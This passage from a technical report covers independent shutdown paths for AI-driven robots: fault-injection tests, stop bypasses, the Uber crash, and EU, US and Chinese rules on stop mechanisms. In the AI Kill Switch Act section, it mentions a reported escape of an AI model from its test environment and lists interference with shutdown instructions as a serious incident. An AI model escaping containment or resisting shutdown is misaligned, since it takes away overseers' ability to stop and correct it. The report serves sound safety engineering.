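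| Delayed inference | Hold back every result by 0.6 s but keep sending 20 commands a second | Trip | When a command relies on an image more than 0.5 s old |
| Power cut to the policy's computer | Pull the plug | Trip | 0.15 s after the last command |
| Power cut to the monitor | Pull the plug | The relays open and the brakes close | 0.05 s |

The engineer should time each test with a separate recorder, since the robot's own log may depend on the part that has just failed.

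The engineer should run the camera tests in an empty, fenced aisle. If the camera is frozen while the robot approaches a dummy, the laser scanner will stop the robot, and the test will pass even if the camera check doesn't work. The engineer should also vary the timing, because when a policy sends its commands in batches, a failure is hardest to catch just after a batch has gone out.

The right response to a lost command stream depends on what the commands specify. UniLabSim lets the watchdog hold the last safe target or go to a safe state. Holding a joint angle may keep an arm still, but the watchdog should put the warehouse robot's wheels in the safe state.

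### After a model update

An update to the policy does not change the brakes, so their last test remains valid unless the robot's top speed or load has changed. But everything that depends on the policy's timing or output needs a new test. A larger model may take longer to process each image, send longer batches or leave too little computing time for a monitor on the same chip. The new policy may also no longer slow down at the floor markers, or may briefly reach the limits more often and cause spurious trips. After each update, engineers should repeat the whole table, then check the liveness rules and count spurious trips in ordinary driving. Any learned monitor that uses the policy's internal features also needs new thresholds.

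This is practical even with monthly updates. Showing a 99% success rate with 95% confidence requires 299 correct responses in a row for each of the eight faults. If each run takes 30 seconds, the full set takes about 20 hours on a robot with its wheels on rollers.

An update can change the limits. UniLabSim generates one file with the joint limits and motor settings for a policy, and recommends using it instead of copying the numbers by hand. This prevents typing errors, but a mistake in the generated file affects both the policy and the check on it. The safety controller should keep its own outer limits and reject any file with values outside them.

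### Why people switch off a stop

Every spurious trip interrupts work, and a worker who has to release the same robot several times a shift has a reason to defeat the stop, for example by running a wire across a relay's contacts. The average probability of failure on demand can be read as the fraction of time the path does not work, so time spent in bypass adds to it. If workers bypass a path with a probability of 0.0044 for 1% of its running time, about 14 minutes in a 24-hour day, the total rises to 0.0144, and the path drops from the SIL 2 range to SIL 1.

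Repairs can have the same effect. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a two-channel system in which each channel has a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, is tested yearly and takes a month to repair. Leaving common-cause failures aside, hidden faults contribute 0.000026 to the average probability that the system fails when needed. If technicians disconnect both channels whenever one needs repair and the machine keeps running, repairs add 0.00146, more than 50 times as much. If the machine is stopped during repairs, they add nothing.

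### The Uber collision

Designers can also disable a stop before a machine reaches its users. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), this braking switched off automatically whenever Uber's computer took over the driving.

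Volvo and Uber gave two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Uber delayed its own emergency braking for a different reason. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard, unless the operator took over sooner. It gave the operator no warning during that second. If the hazard remained and hard braking could still prevent the collision, the car braked hard. If hard braking could not prevent it, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

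| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | The software recognises an emergency and starts the one-second delay |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | The delay ends, the alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

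Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped much less. Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second. Like the delay, this limit made the ride smoother but weakened the emergency stop. At the speeds NTSB gives, braking at once within that limit would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 miles an hour. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 miles an hour.

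Uber then removed the delay and, with Volvo's help, solved the two compatibility problems. It moved its radars to another frequency, and the companies agreed when each system's braking command would take priority. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on while the computer was driving. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, compared with 45 before the crash.

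### Making a bypass unnecessary and visible

The Uber case suggests that engineers should treat frequent false trips as a fault to repair. They can record which check caused each trip and start with the check that causes the most. If low sun through a loading door causes half the trips, a blind on the door may prevent them without any change to the trip limits.

Workers also need a permitted way to do jobs that the normal limits prevent, such as moving a robot that has stopped against a shelf, so that they have less reason to bridge a relay. A key switch could allow movement at up to 250 millimetres per second while someone holds down a button, and restore the normal limits when they release it.

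The safety controller can detect a bridged relay by opening each contact at startup and checking that the voltage behind it disappears. If a wire runs across the contact, the voltage remains and the safety controller keeps the robot from starting. A similar check could have prevented the arrangement in the Uber car by giving the learned controller power for the motors only while the shutdown path was switched on and had passed its self-tests.

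Test tools can also become a bypass. Wen and Tan's serial connection accepts a command that clears all of a channel's recorded faults. This is convenient in a laboratory, but a robot in service should accept such commands only when a key switch has already disabled its motors.

### Restarting after a safety stop

A robot that restarts by itself can injure someone checking why it stopped. According to Wen and Tan's summary of ISO 13849-1, the stop must remain in force until it is safe to restart. If the risk assessment calls for a manual reset, a person must perform it as a separate action. The reset must not set the machine moving, only allow it to accept a separate start command. The reset button should be where anyone pressing it would notice a person in the danger zone.

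The prototype follows most of this sequence. After an emergency stop, someone has to release the stop button and then press a separate reset button. The channels respond to the moment the reset button is pressed, so taping it down does not keep resetting them. They then repeat their startup checks before allowing operation again.

A warehouse robot that pauses for someone crossing the aisle can restart automatically, because nothing has failed and the scanner can confirm that the person has left. If it stops because a camera froze or the policy stopped sending commands, it should stay still until someone resets it, even if the fault seems to clear, since an intermittent fault may return once the robot is moving. An aircraft in flight cannot wait for a manual reset, but its backup controller can keep control until it lands.

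The safety controller should record the cause of a shutdown before it allows a reset. In Wen and Tan's prototype, leaving the error state clears the fault flags, so a reset would erase the evidence unless it had been recorded separately. At Salem, operators restarted the reactor without discovering that its breakers had failed, and the breakers failed again three days later. The robot's record should include which check tripped, the model version, the trip limits, and the last few seconds of commands and sensor readings. It should be stored in memory that the policy cannot change.

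If the record also includes the stopping distance, each real stop provides some of the information that a proof test would. Suppose the robot should stop in 0.94 metres but takes 1.2 metres. If the reaction time was normal, it braked at only about 1.4 metres per second squared instead of 2, and a technician should inspect the brakes before the robot drives again.

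## What standards and laws require

An assessor deciding whether to approve the warehouse robot must separate legal requirements from good practice. A law binds companies from the date it applies, which can be years after lawmakers adopt it. A standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it binding. In the EU, a manufacturer who follows a standard that the European Commission has listed under a law can presume that the product meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Agency guidance is not binding, but after an accident a court may ask why a company ignored it. A bill imposes no duties until it passes. The status of each text below is as of early December 2026.

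### Machinery sold in the EU

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It is the most important of these texts for a robot manufacturer because it is binding law about physical machines.

Like the directive, it requires an emergency stop on most machines. The exceptions include hand-held machines and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode and, as under the ISO standard, must not replace other safeguards. After an ordinary stop, the machine must cut the energy to its actuators. If the job requires the power to stay on, as in a category 2 stop, the machine must monitor whether it remains stopped.

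The regulation adds rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic". Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. If the warehouse robot's movement space is a set of aisles, the safety controller can enforce that limit with floor beacons that the policy cannot alter.

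The regulation requires that a fault in the hardware or logic of any control system not lead to a hazardous situation. A policy that drives a robot at a worker would be hard to defend under this requirement, even if its manufacturer argued that the rules for systems that evolve during operation do not apply because the policy's weights stay fixed after training.

An outside body must assess any self-evolving system based on machine learning that performs a safety function. This could include a learned monitor that stops a robot when it detects a hand near its blade. A learned driving policy behind a conventional shutdown path would not need outside assessment under this requirement, so manufacturers have a commercial motive to keep the final decision to stop in simple, fixed logic.

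For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation also describes a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop the machine or send it to a safe position. A remote stop depends on the network, and the regulation requires that a failed wireless connection not create a hazard. The machine therefore needs a local response to a lost connection as well as a stop button in the control room.

### The stop button in the AI Act

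Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to detect anomalies, override the system's output, and halt it in a safe state using a "'stop' button or a similar procedure."

The mention of a safe state is useful because it rules out a button that just cuts a drone's motors over a crowd. But the article concerns human oversight, so the stop still depends on an attentive operator, and "a similar procedure" could be just a software command. The Machinery Regulation offers firmer support to an assessor who wants a separate stop path.

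The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The assessor should first check in the amended text whether the robot's policy counts as high-risk, and which requirements for machines come from the AI Act and which from the Machinery Regulation.

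### Standards for AI in safety functions

Engineers can apply the usual standards for shutdown paths, such as IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 13849 for machines, regardless of what controls the machine. IEC 60204-1 defines the stop categories, and ISO 25785-1 will cover robots that may fall over. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI itself. It is a technical report, so it describes methods without setting requirements, and a company cannot certify a product against it.

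The report sorts AI by its relation to the safety function. The examples in the last column apply its levels to the warehouse robot.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | It is part of the safety function | A learned monitor that retracts the blade |
| B | Engineers use it to develop the safety function | A model that proposes the size of the scanner's zones |
| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it | The driving policy |
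| D | It is outside, and separation prevents any effect | A model on another computer that forecasts orders |

The driving policy belongs in level C even if it shares no parts with the shutdown path, because it affects how often the robot needs to stop. Suppose the protective stop fails once in 10,000 demands. If a cautious policy causes ten demands a day, the stop fails about once every three years. If an updated policy drives less cautiously and causes 100 demands a day, the stop fails about once every 100 days, even with the same shutdown path.

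The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I using existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough on their own for Class II, but known methods can fill the gaps. Class III has no such methods yet. A small network whose properties a verifier can prove might fit Class I or II. A vision-language model used to detect whether a hand is near the blade looks more like Class III, and an assessor should be reluctant to accept it at level A.

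The report's remedies include a supervision function that keeps the AI within safe limits and a mechanism that switches to a backup, much like the Simplex architecture. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can contain requirements, so an assessor can check a system against it, but it is still voluntary. The assessor should confirm a part's publication status before citing it.

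### Montana's missing shutdown clause

As first written, Montana's Senate Bill 212, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), would have required anyone whose AI system controls a critical infrastructure facility to be able to disable that control and return the facility to people "within a reasonable amount of time". It would also have required them to plan how to keep the facility running without the AI, and to review and test that plan every year. This early text explains the bill's reputation as a law that requires a shutdown capability for AI in critical infrastructure.

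The amended version drops these duties, including the requirements for a way to disable the AI, a return to human control and a yearly test. It requires only that the company develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the US standards institute. A plan that the company has prepared under federal requirements also counts.

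The governor signed the act in April 2025, and the final law appears to have kept the weaker duty. LegiPlex's *Montana Senate Bill SB212* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists a risk management policy as the only duty for operators of critical infrastructure. Its caption still mentions "requiring shutdowns", which will mislead anyone who reads only the caption. An assessor should not cite the act as requiring a kill switch without finding that requirement in the codified text.

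Even the weaker duty may not apply to a learned controller. The second version limits the duty to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but does not define that term. Other US laws and bills use the term for decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. A company could therefore argue that it does not cover opening a valve at a waterworks, even though doing so can have consequences.

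The act's main purpose is to limit government. It requires any state restriction on the private use of computing to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. A state agency that required a separate stop might have to defend its rule under that test, and would probably have a good case because of the harm a failed stop can cause.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

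The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses "kill switch" to mean something other than a machine's own stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the bill responds to incidents such as the escape of an OpenAI model from its test environment. The bill is not law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

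The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It applies only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Very few robot makers would meet these conditions. OpenVLA, a robot policy with 7 billion weights, took about 21,500 hours of chip time to train. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $43,000, not counting the cost of training the existing models it builds on.

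Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing outputs, cut off users and shut the model down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Serious incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown instruction, and a loss of control. A company could ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. A company that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

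An order of this kind could still affect a robot that gets its commands from a large model in the cloud. When the model stops, the commands stop too, and the robot then depends on its watchdog. Every robot using the model would lose it at the same moment, much as the Baidu cars in Wuhan reportedly all lost contact with their servers. The bill requires the company to notify operators only after it receives the order, and only as far as practicable.

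The bill requires the department, when writing its rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and measures such as moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But it contains no rule about the machine receiving the model's commands. A designer should therefore treat a government shutdown as another way to lose the command stream and include it in the fault tests.

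### Guidance for industrial plants

In December 2025, nine government agencies in seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published the most detailed advice for plants. Their guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, is voluntary and covers *operational technology*, meaning the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

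The agencies want every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds in advance, so that the plant reverts to its non-AI system when the AI's output falls below them. Operators should also limit the AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices.

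Conventional automation is usually a better fallback than manual control, which may suit the reactor described earlier but is too slow for the warehouse robot. Manual control also requires people who can still run the plant. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may lose these skills, so a company that names manual control as its fallback should have its operators practise it.

The guidance's advice on alternative sensors comes close to a liveness check. It says staff should learn to check the AI's output against vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. Where the AI changes the control logic itself, other sensors can also provide a point at which a person steps in. An independent flow measurement would have served this purpose at Buncefield. But the agencies present this mainly as a matter of staff training and human oversight, and do not ask for an automatic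 trip when two measurements disagree.

The guidance states that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants, because they can make up plausible but false information. The warning does not cover all trained models. The guidance lists small predictive models on local controllers, which can help keep equipment in a known safe state, among the existing or possible uses.

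Several other recommendations match the design rules for a separate shutdown path. The agencies prefer that plants push data out to the AI system, through one-way links if possible, so that the AI has no permanent route back in. They also advise operators to compare the rate of false alarms with the rate of real ones, the calculation that made most learned failure detectors look unusable for triggering a stop. But they do not ask for the fallback to have its own power, processor or final element. They recommend testing the AI system thoroughly, first away from the live plant, but do not mention regular tests of the fallback.

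### China's rules for humanoid robots

China expects to make more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026. Its ministries issued several texts about robots within a few weeks at the end of the year. Two of the texts mention a way to switch something off, but only one of those two concerns the robot's physical actions.

China's science ministry released ethics guidelines for intelligent robot research and development on 30 November. According to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*, robots must stay under effective human supervision, and developers must give people a way to take control and to pause, adjust or terminate the robot's operation. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) describes the same mechanisms. For robots that keep learning in use, developers must also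 set up a dedicated form of human oversight and consider how the learning affects it.

These demands are sensible, and the last is rare. A robot that keeps learning may change its timing or movements after engineers have set the monitor's limits. The guidelines also call for a new risk assessment after a major technical update or a change of use, according to Science and Technology Daily's *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (2026). The English accounts use the word "must", but People's Daily's *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引* (2026) reports that the ministry issued the guidelines for researchers' reference.

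The other off switch appears in a proposal from China's industry ministry, MIIT. Its notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invites comments from 3 to 9 December on plans for nine mandatory standards for humanoids. One of them, on ethical design, would let a user turn off a robot's "emotional mode" with one touch, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The robot would also have to identify itself as a robot and get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact.

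Turning off the emotional mode would change how the robot talks and behaves towards its user, but it need not remove torque from any joint. A robot that is crushing someone's hand could keep doing so after the mode is turned off, so an assessor should not count this button as part of a shutdown path.

A physical stop would fit better in the planned standards for electrical and mechanical safety, but the ministry is still consulting on whether to start them. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports an 18-month drafting period for the ethics standard. If work starts early in 2027, it would be ready around mid-2028.

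China has already published six other national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that they recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. At that speed, with fast detection and the same brakes, the warehouse robot would stop in 19 centimetres instead of 94. It would need to be about one metre from a person walking towards it, compared with 2.54 metres at full speed. A humanoid may take longer to stop because it has to keep its balance.

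The same standards require a humanoid to update the measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second and to calculate whole-body movements within 20 milliseconds. These limits on delay are useful, but the update rate alone, like a heartbeat signal, does not prove liveness.

### How the texts compare

| Text and status | Is a stop required? | Must it be independent? | Must liveness be checked? | Must it be tested? |
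|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation: law, applies from January 2027 | Yes, an emergency stop on most machines | It must work in every mode, and control faults must not create hazards | A failed wireless connection must not create a hazard | An outside body assesses learned safety functions |
| AI Act, Article 14: law, duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Yes, a button or similar procedure for high-risk systems | The stop must lead to a safe state | Overseers must be able to detect anomalies | Other articles require tests of the AI system before sale |
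| ISO/IEC TR 5469: technical report | No requirements | Describes supervision and backups | No requirements | No requirements |
| Montana SB 212, second version: the act became law in 2025 | No, an amendment removed it | No | No | No, an amendment removed the yearly test |
| AI Kill Switch Act: bill | Yes, for the model but not the machine | No | No | Only a check after an order |
| CISA principles: voluntary guidance | Recommends a fallback | No | Recommends alternative sensors | Recommends tests of the AI system |
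| China's research guidelines: advisory | People must be able to pause or terminate operation | Dedicated human oversight for highly autonomous robots | Developers consider how learning affects oversight | New risk assessment after major changes |
| China's ethics standard: proposal | Only for the emotional mode | Still to be drafted | Still to be drafted | Still to be drafted |

An assessor can base a request for a liveness check on the Machinery Regulation's general rule that faults in the control system must not lead to hazardous situations. If a camera keeps delivering an old image and the robot drives into a worker as a result, such a fault has led to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must already carry out a risk assessment, so the assessor can ask that it cover frozen and replayed sensor data, with a time limit and a fault-injection test for each.
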